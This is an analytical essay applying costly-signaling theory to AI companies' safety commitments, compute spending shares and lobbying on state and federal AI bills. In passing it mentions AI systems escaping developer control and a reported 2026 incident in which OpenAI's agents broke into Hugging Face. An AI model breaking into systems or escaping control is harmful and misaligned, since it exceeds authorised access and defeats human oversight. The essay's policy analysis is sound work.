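The same problem arises between states when one threatens to fight for an ally and its rival suspects a bluff. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that a state could make its commitments credible by tying its own hands (Reiter 2025, *Introduction*). *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares this with sinking costs. Leaders who tie their hands make a public commitment and suffer at home if they break it, while those who sink costs incur them immediately, for example by mobilising troops. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

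Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these signals differ in when the sender takes a loss and in whether that loss depends on what the sender does next. Combining these two differences gives four mechanisms. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023). The examples in the table are CSET's.

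| Mechanism | When the sender pays | What the payment depends on | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | Nothing; the money is gone | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | Nothing; the payments are due regardless | Long-term verification of AI systems |
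| Reducible costs | At once | The sender can offset the cost by what it does later | Investment in models that people can interpret |

Real signals often combine several mechanisms. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, which is a sunk cost to build and an installment cost to maintain. In his experiments, signals of all four kinds gained credibility when the cost was high, but only those with reducible costs did when the cost was low.

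Unlike sunk costs, installment costs are ones the sender may be able to stop paying. Quek argues that such a signal may then need tied hands to support it. Anthropic's compute contracts don't have this weakness because the company cannot cancel them.

CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action whose sender will suffer a loss if it backs down. That is looser than Spence's condition, because it doesn't require an insincere sender to lose at least as much as it gains. A public promise to test models binds a company only if customers, staff or regulators would punish it for stopping. CSET warns that companies may weigh losses differently from governments and that officials can misread a signal when they lack the background to judge it.

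### The Claude delay and OpenAI's board

A CSET case study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner compares how OpenAI and Anthropic released language models. OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023, describing the risks it had found in testing and what it had done about them. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back until a similarly capable product was on the market. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought the system card was the weaker signal because the excitement over ChatGPT overshadowed it. They praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's launch seemed to have set off. They classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost, and wrote that its motive was to promote responsible norms in the industry, not to win a larger market share later.

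Spence's condition makes the contrast less clear. The delay would separate a careful company from a careless one only if a careless company in Anthropic's position would have launched. In 2022 Anthropic was a small firm with far less money and computing power than its rivals, so it may have had other reasons to wait. Outsiders also cannot easily observe the motive the study gives. A reputation for restraint helps a company sell to banks and hospitals, so Anthropic might have recovered some of what it lost, which would make the loss a reducible cost. The system card cost little to publish, but it contained unflattering facts about OpenAI's product, which are the more informative kind of message in Crawford and Sobel's model.

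Toner was a director of OpenAI when the study appeared. Altman met her to complain, then wrote to colleagues about it in an email that The New York Times saw. According to Futurism, he reprimanded her and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company over a data leak. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. The theory supports him on this, because readers expect directors to favour their own company and so learn more from a director's criticism than from a rival's.

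The quarrel then became part of a larger one. Charles Duhigg, citing a person familiar with the events, reported in The New Yorker that Altman had played directors against one another to force Toner off the board (The Decoder, *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*). Toner later said that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked about her account. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

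The paper was at most a small part of the reason. The directors said they could not trust what Altman told them, and they had other examples. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes Altman telling the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved one. According to the Daily Journal, Toner testified in 2026 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. If her account of the quarrel is right, the paper mattered mainly because Altman's response to it gave the directors another reason to distrust him.

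Others dispute how much safety contributed to Altman's dismissal. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reports that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board afterwards, cited a review in which the law firm WilmerHale rejected the idea that any safety concern had made it necessary to replace him. That doesn't contradict the directors who cited his honesty. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk's lawyers used those directors' testimony to attack Altman's credibility in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with Altman, but it was deciding Musk's claims, not whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

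### Whether Anthropic's restraint lasted

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. A year later it released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its rivals' best models on most standard tests. Critics say Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier. Whatever they said in private, the 2022 delay did not become a lasting general policy of letting others go first.

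That does not show that the delay was insincere. Giving up revenue in one year is evidence of what a company's leaders wanted that year, but it doesn't commit them to anything afterwards. To make the restraint last, Anthropic would have needed to bind itself, for instance with a contract that let an outside body block a release. The CSET study credited Anthropic with contributing to shared expectations across the industry, but these would have bound the company only if someone had penalised it for dropping them.

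Anthropic held back another model, Mythos, in April 2026, giving access to only about forty companies. It said the model could find thousands of unpatched security holes in widely used software. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that sceptics suspected Anthropic of lacking the computing power to serve more customers, while the company said its motive was purely safety. If Anthropic had spare chips, the restriction cost it the revenue they could have earned. If not, it gave up very little, and even a careless company would have limited access. Records of how much capacity Anthropic had free that month would be better evidence than either side's explanation.

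The title of Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* makes a broader charge. A company that keeps its promises only when they cost less than its reputation is worth will look the same as a sincere company until a promise costs more. The sacrifices Amodei listed in his reply to Calvin therefore distinguish Anthropic from such a company only if they cost more than the reputation they earned was worth.

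### When safety is also a selling point

Developers use safety to market themselves as well as practising it. When Anthropic loosened its safety policy in 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She argues that from its first policy, Anthropic had concentrated on possible future catastrophes at the expense of the harm its chatbot could do now, such as ordinary errors. Her criticism has some support in the theory. A company can promise to deal with a danger that hasn't arrived without spending anything yet, so a careless company can make that promise as easily as a careful one, while fixing today's errors takes staff and money now.

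Warnings can also promote a product. A developer that says its model could help bring down a power grid is also saying that the model is very capable, which may interest investors and military buyers. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about dangers that include bioterrorism and AI systems escaping human control. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* quotes a line from it saying that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", which a reader can take as a reason to pass strict laws or to buy shares.

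In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the public doesn't know the direction of an AI developer's bias. A developer that fears regulation wants its models to look safer than they are, while one that is raising money may want them to look more powerful, and so more dangerous. Jiang describes a related study by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken, in which investors were unsure whether a stock analyst's interests matched their own. Analysts could convey bad news credibly but not good news, because investors knew that any bias would be towards optimism. People who hear an AI company warn about its own product often don't know which way the company is biased, so a warning alone is weaker evidence than it would be from a company with an obvious interest in reassuring them.

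Some safety claims that help sales still deserve trust. A hospital that wants a reliable model and a developer that wants to keep the hospital as a customer have much the same interest, as Sally and Rayco did in the first example. The developer profits by being safe as long as the hospital can tell when the model fails. The claim deserves less trust where the buyer can't check it, or where someone other than the buyer would suffer the harm. An engineered pathogen would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the developer, so competition for customers gives the developer little reason to be truthful about that risk.

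## What spending on safety shows

Chips running a safety experiment can't train a new model or serve customers at the same time. Spending on safety therefore requires a developer to give something up, which most statements about safety do not. But an outsider can't reliably infer a company's priorities from the share of its compute that goes to safety, because the company decides which work counts as safety and what the total includes. Even an accurate share is an average over everything the company did, so it doesn't show what the company puts first when its goals conflict. Better evidence would be which team gets additional compute when a safety team and a product team both want it.

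### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

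*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, who agreed that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets each quarter and let teams ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but its leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. OODAloop relays a similar account from a member of the team, who said that OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised compute. Neither account includes a figure for how much compute the team received. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of an investigation in The New Yorker, puts the team's share at 1–2%.

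One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The 20% might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The table applies these readings to invented figures, in which the compute secured by July 2023 provides 100 units a year and the company's total compute doubles every year, reaching 800 units in year 4.

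| Reading of the promise | Units for the team, years 1 to 4 | Share of all compute in year 1 | Share of all compute in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20% | 2.5% |
| 5% each year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5% | 0.6% |
| Most of it in the last year | 2, 2, 2, 14 | 2% | 1.8% |

OpenAI had promised the team a share of the compute it held on one date, so the team's share of the whole company's compute would have shrunk as OpenAI grew, even under the reading of the promise most generous to the team. Under the least generous reading, a team with 1–2% in its first year was on schedule. The shortfall alone therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI had broken the promise by May 2024. Disbanding the team is stronger evidence that it did, because the team could no longer receive the rest of the compute. OpenAI could still have given that compute to other safety researchers, since it folded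 the team into its wider research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024).

The refused requests are better evidence than either. Each refusal was a decision by people who knew why the team wanted a particular batch of chips and preferred to use it elsewhere. Their reasons are less clear. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and said the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They also described an approach that put testing the models OpenAI was building ahead of theoretical work on future ones. If they had believed all along that testing did more for safety, they could have refused the team's requests without caring less about safety. But they gave this explanation only after the resignations had embarrassed the company, and OpenAI did not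 answer Kahn's questions.

Who made the decisions also matters. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's difficulties worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the removal and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the difficulties had existed from the start, in which case the change of power explains less of them.

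Most of these people spoke anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause and that OpenAI had never used it. Leike still took a financial risk by criticising the company under his own name, which makes his account more credible.

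### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its compute goes to safety, how much of its research AI performs, and how well it oversees its AI agents. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July went to safety. This included work on alignment (trying to make models act as their makers intend), interpretability (examining what happens inside a model), and evaluations. Of the research compute that AI agents directed, 12% went to safety.

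If Anthropic classified both figures in the same way, agents directed at most half of its research compute, because 12% of half the compute is already 6% of the total. Much of the rest probably went to large training runs, which count as capability work. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less compute than those runs. A developer that starts training a bigger model therefore lowers its safety share that week even if it cancels no safety experiments, and one week in July may not be typical.

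The 6% is also a share of research compute, so it leaves out the chips that serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At least $5.93 billion of that, about 66%, went to training, research and internal use. If the July share held for the whole half-year, safety research used roughly $360 million of compute, or 4% of the total and about 2% of revenue. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the same disclosure as 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources going to "safety monitoring". That overstates the effort and describes it as monitoring what models do, when the disclosure was about safety research.

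The $360 million was a sacrifice. Anthropic told investors that its customers wanted more compute than it had, so it could probably have sold some of this capacity. Compute used to serve customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue per dollar on average, although the next dollar might have earned less. Capability research took more than fifteen times as much compute as safety work, but a developer can expect better models to repay it. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the prospectus calls safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. Spending on work with unclear returns is better evidence of concern than spending the company expects to recoup.

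### How the classification rule moves the number

Some research makes models both safer and more capable. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers made them less likely to produce harmful text and much easier to sell. Anyone calculating the share of spending that goes to safety must decide how to classify such work.

According to Reuters reporter Aditya Soni, Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and for that reason called its figures conservative. Soni's wording suggests that Anthropic sorted projects by their main benefit and counted ties as capability work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for public reports on compute, under which any work with some benefit to capability counts as capability work, even if it helps safety more.

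Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute and uses 3 for work that helps only safety, 3 for work that mainly helps safety, 10 for work that helps safety and capability equally, 14 for work that mainly helps capability, and 70 for work that helps only capability.

| Rule | Units counted as safety | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Any benefit to capability makes it capability work | 3 | 3% |
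| The main benefit decides, and ties count as capability | 3 + 3 | 6% |
| The main benefit decides, and ties count as safety | 3 + 3 + 10 | 16% |
| Any benefit to safety makes it safety work | 3 + 3 + 10 + 14 | 30% |

The developer could report anything from 3% to 30% without changing how it uses its chips. Anthropic did not count ties between safety and capability as safety, which lowers the share it reports and makes its 6% more believable than a figure from a company that did. But the 6% would still include projects that mainly served safety and also helped capability, so Dean and Larsen's rule might lower it.

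The best way to classify research that serves both safety and capabilities depends on what the spending figure is for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that could support a legal or voluntary limit on capability research. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else, because a company under a limit would relabel whatever it could. That rule is sensible for a limit, but it understates safety spending, so an observer judging how much a company cares about safety would learn more from seeing the mixed work on a separate line.

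### Average shares and the next unit

Two developers can report spending the same share of research compute on safety when one's share is rising and the other's is falling. Suppose each doubled its research compute in a year from 100 units to 200, and each now spends 12 units on safety, so both report 6%. If the first spent 2 units on safety a year earlier, 10 of its 100 new units went to safety, a marginal share of 10%. If the second spent 11, only one of its new units went to safety, a marginal share of 1%. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and a second figure made with the same method would show whether its share is rising or falling.

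A low share can also fit with serious concern if safety research gains little from extra chips. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute can't test their ideas, and compute without researchers has nothing worth running. He uses a formula in which

progress in software = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, up to a constant.

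Suppose, as a rough guide, that the formula holds separately for safety research and capability research, and that the staff on each stays the same. If a company that spends 6 units on safety and 94 on capability moved 6 units from capability to safety, its safety research would become 37% faster (2^0.45 ≈ 1.37) and its capability research about 3% slower. A company that refused this exchange would have to value 3% of its capability progress more than a 37% gain in its safety progress.

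Now suppose that safety research depends only weakly on compute, with an exponent of 0.03. Doubling its compute would then speed it up by only 2%, and a company that valued the two kinds of progress equally would not change the 6%. An outsider who sees only the 6% can't tell these cases apart.

Both views are probably partly right. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's point that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute. But Superalignment's members kept asking for more chips, so they evidently thought that a lack of compute was holding them back. The argument from scarce experts also weakens as AI agents do more of the research, because a developer that is short of safety researchers can use some of its chips to run agents that do safety work.

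### Counting people

If expertise is the scarcer input, the number of people working on safety may be a better measure than compute. Headcount has the same classification problem, and company reorganisations distort it further. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI dissolved a six-person Mission Alignment team, which had spent 16 months turning safety principles into daily practice. The closure shows that OpenAI no longer wanted a separate team for this work, but the same people may have continued it elsewhere in the company.

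Departures are harder to explain as reorganisation. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024 after working on the safety of advanced AI, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Some of them may have left for money or a better job. Leike and Schulman both moved to Anthropic, a rival, so some of the safety expertise that OpenAI lost stayed in the field.

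Staff and compute figures are more useful together than separately. If a developer had 15% of its researchers working on safety and gave them 6% of its research compute, each safety researcher would have about a third as much compute as each capability researcher. Safety work might need less compute, or the developer might have refused to provide more, and the safety researchers would know which.

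### A fixed share, and $900 billion of commitments

In 2023 a group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, called on large AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A fixed share of the current budget improves on OpenAI's promise because it grows with the company. It also makes the average and marginal shares equal, since a third of every new dollar goes to safety.

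The proposal covers whole budgets, including salaries, so Anthropic's 6% of compute isn't directly comparable with it. Tom's Hardware describes Anthropic's research spending as mostly compute. If compute made up three quarters of that spending, the 6% would be 4.5% of research spending, and even if every researcher worked on safety, the total would be only about 30%. To reach a third, Anthropic would have to shift more compute to safety or count more of its mixed work as safety.

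Others would make the shift depend on the level of risk. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that governments define when automated AI research becomes a severe risk. Past that threshold, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads existing AI faster. Spreading existing AI isn't safety research. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a slowdown, capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and serving customers rises to 51%. Such a slowdown would give the world more time without requiring the company to spend much more on safety.

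Anthropic has promised far more money to its suppliers of compute than it has ever reported spending on safety. The $900.9 billion total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) comes from the amended prospectus of 10 November and is mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Earlier estimates were lower because they counted different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* traces a figure of at least $518 billion to a confidential draft that covered a decade. Reuters reported that Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of that sum whether or not it used the capacity. Some of the other commitments are easier to leave, such as the contract with Musk's SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice after an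 initial period.

These commitments don't show how Anthropic will divide the new capacity. The prospectus describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how the company decides the split. If safety research kept its 4% share, it would get about $2.8 billion of the $70.7 billion, many times what it got in the first half of 2026. But the 4% is an estimate for one week, and if revenue disappoints, the company will be free to use fewer of its chips for safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. That may be how lawyers write for investors, but the filing also gives shareholders little reason to expect such costs.

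### What would make the shares comparable

Anthropic has suggested that other developers publish the same measurements, and it acknowledges that no standard method exists. Without one, nobody could properly compare a share from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI with Anthropic's 6%. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed a different kind of measurement, perplexity, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Publishing it helped OpenAI's rivals by giving them a clearer view of the company's progress, but it measures how capable the models are, not what OpenAI spends on making them safe.

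Dean and Larsen describe how a comparable report on compute could work. A developer would log every job that runs on its chips, with its owner, the type of chip and the time used. It would convert the different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs into categories and estimate how much capacity was idle. It might publish the split every two weeks, with the conversion rates, the method and the likely error. In their invented example, 64% goes to capability research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that check for misuse, 4% to other research and 2% to serving customers whose data the company trains on, while 7% is idle. The 4% for other research is about 6% of research compute, so the same safety effort looks about 50% larger if the company leaves customers and idle chips out of the total.

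To expose mislabelled work, the report would describe perhaps thirty projects from outside the capability category, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. An outside auditor would check the figures. Anthropic has already said it will let independent evaluators monitor measures such as its safety share. Dean and Larsen want the figures published where false ones have legal consequences, first in the safety frameworks that California law requires and later in financial reports.

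They estimate that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to confirm that a developer has cut its capability research by two thirds. But if the error means six percentage points of a company's compute, it is larger than the share Anthropic seems to devote to safety research, and such an audit could not show whether that share had doubled or disappeared.

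An audit of totals would also miss refusals of safety teams' requests for compute, which were the most informative decisions in OpenAI's case. The public learned that Superalignment's requests had been refused only because people talked to reporters, some of them risking their jobs or shares. A developer could publish the same information by reporting how much compute its safety teams requested each quarter, how much they received, and which uses took priority when they received less.

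## What lobbying and campaign money show

Outsiders can often see what a company asks a legislature to change, but they rarely see it refuse chips to its safety team. Legislators specify in a bill which companies must do what, who can enforce the requirements and which other laws the bill overrides, so a company that asks them to delete a clause is choosing between two texts on a known date. A call for "regulation", such as Altman's to the US Senate in 2023, involves no such choice, because the word covers everything from a duty to publish a report to a ban on training models.

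Legislators can often pass a strict version of a bill, a weaker version, or nothing. A company that offers its support if they weaken the bill shows that it prefers the weaker version to the strict one, but not whether it prefers the strict version to no law. If they make the changes and the company still objects, it probably prefers no law or is holding out for a different one. A company's request also depends on what it thinks can pass, as with Frieden's firm that asks for a tariff because it can't get a quota.

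### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should make such rules and that California's would endanger innovation.

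Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it, mainly by dropping a proposed state agency and limiting enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Musk also thought California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed it that September.

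OpenAI's opposition to the amended bill suggests that it preferred no state law. Anthropic's letters show that it preferred the amended bill to the original and, by a small margin, to no bill. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei gave a reason for caution about legislation in those years. Anthropic expected dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons, but it was less clear how they would appear or how to test for them, so laws written in advance might have achieved little. This later explanation fits what Anthropic asked for in 2024, which was to let companies design their own precautions and hold them responsible for the results.

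Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it before the legislature's final vote in September 2025, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had accepted comparable federal or European rules as complying with California's. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed, and did so when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous. But Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law's main requirement changed little for it.

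### New York, Illinois and Colorado

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic took no official position, but Jack Clark, one of its founders, called the bill too broad and worried about its effect on smaller companies. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who co-wrote it, replied that it didn't apply to them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result and called for a federal law. Because they praised the act after its content was settled, their statements are weaker evidence than a letter sent during the negotiations would have been.

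In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers from liability when their models cause critical harm. A company that objected to state laws on principle would have opposed it. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI judges state bills by what they would require of it, though it could reply that several similar state laws would lead towards a national standard.

Musk's support for AI regulation has varied with the particular law. Two years after he backed SB 1047, his company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The replacement relies on giving people notice, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said it dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends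 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Overriding state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. For a developer, this replaces up to fifty sets of rules with one and may remove the strictest. In 2025 senators considered banning state AI laws for ten years. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei opposed the ban because AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year freeze, and that he wanted a national transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

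In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a compromise, which Kelley (2026) describes in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Their draft became the FRONTIER Act in July. As introduced, the act would stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers.

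Anthropic also published its own framework in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Anthropic wanted Congress to override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

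On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to stop a model.

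| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Amodei's proposal, 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Bars new state duties in three areas | Bars them in the same areas and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | States may go further than federal law |
| Evaluators | Must meet federal standards and hold a licence | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Government agencies or licensed outsiders do the tests |
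| Blocking a model | Gives the government stronger emergency powers than the draft | Requires a court order and proof of imminent danger | Lets the government block training or use if safeguards lag behind capabilities |

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but Calvin pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider how the public might suffer if the model stayed in use. Without licensing, evaluators could compete for customers by offering the easiest audits. The draft would displace most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. Bores said that it was weaker than Anthropic's June framework and therefore failed the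 company's condition for overriding state law.

Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* also quotes a more sympathetic critic, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI. He credited Anthropic with offering a fairly reasonable bill when other frontier developers had offered none. Bullock also suggested that there might be an innocent reason for the bill's weakest parts, the powers to write rules and to shut models down in an emergency. A president hostile to a particular company could abuse these powers most easily, and Anthropic had already clashed with the administration over military uses of its models.

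Distrust of the president explains why Anthropic would want a judge involved, but not why the judge would have to weigh only the harms of blocking a model. Nor does it explain why states should lose the power to suspend one, even though state courts would be a check on a hostile president. A company that feared only abuse could have proposed a brief emergency block followed by a quick court hearing. A wish to avoid being stopped better explains those clauses, whether Anthropic wanted that for profit or because it thinks the world is safer with its models in use.

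Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the damage threshold came from California law and that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass a bill that didn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. He also said that the draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. Mowshowitz accepted that this court power was a big improvement, but noted that the threshold would have excluded the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Cimino promised to narrow the preemption clause and to give states a role in setting standards for evaluators and requiring companies to be able to shut down their models.

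Amodei's proposal of 30 November reversed the draft's position on state laws. It would make federal law a minimum that states may exceed, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the new rules. The criticism or the summer's incidents may have persuaded him. But the Democrats had won both houses of Congress four weeks earlier, and on 19 November Trahan had announced that she was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stronger state laws would survive. By then, asking Congress to override those laws would probably have failed, so Anthropic gave up little by changing its position.

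The company's shares also rose about 9% that day, according to Gupta (2026), *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, though other news may have contributed. The proposal stops short of a halt to AI development, which Amodei calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in a quotation in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright.

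The leak exposed a kind of influence that outsiders usually miss. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues published interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. The experts mostly feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Fifteen named agenda-setting (shaping the questions and options that policymakers consider) as a channel of influence, and 13 named open advocacy. A company that shapes the first draft of a bill may have no reason to ask for amendments later, so its public letters would make it look more accommodating than it was.

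### What the lobbying totals leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) calculates that this was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

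US disclosure forms list the bills and issues that lobbyists worked on, but not which side they took, so total lobbying spending combines efforts that work against each other. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Anthropic, by contrast, has pressed for stricter export controls.

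The amounts are also too small to show how much the companies care. Even if Anthropic had spent the whole $7.5 million itself, it would have been less than 0.1% of its average quarterly revenue in the first half of the year. The rise in spending mainly shows that Congress had more business affecting these companies, and one would expect that rise whether they wanted strict rules or lax ones.

### The two super PAC networks

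A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks opposed each other on AI policy in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
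|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety; Anthropic gave to a linked non-profit |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

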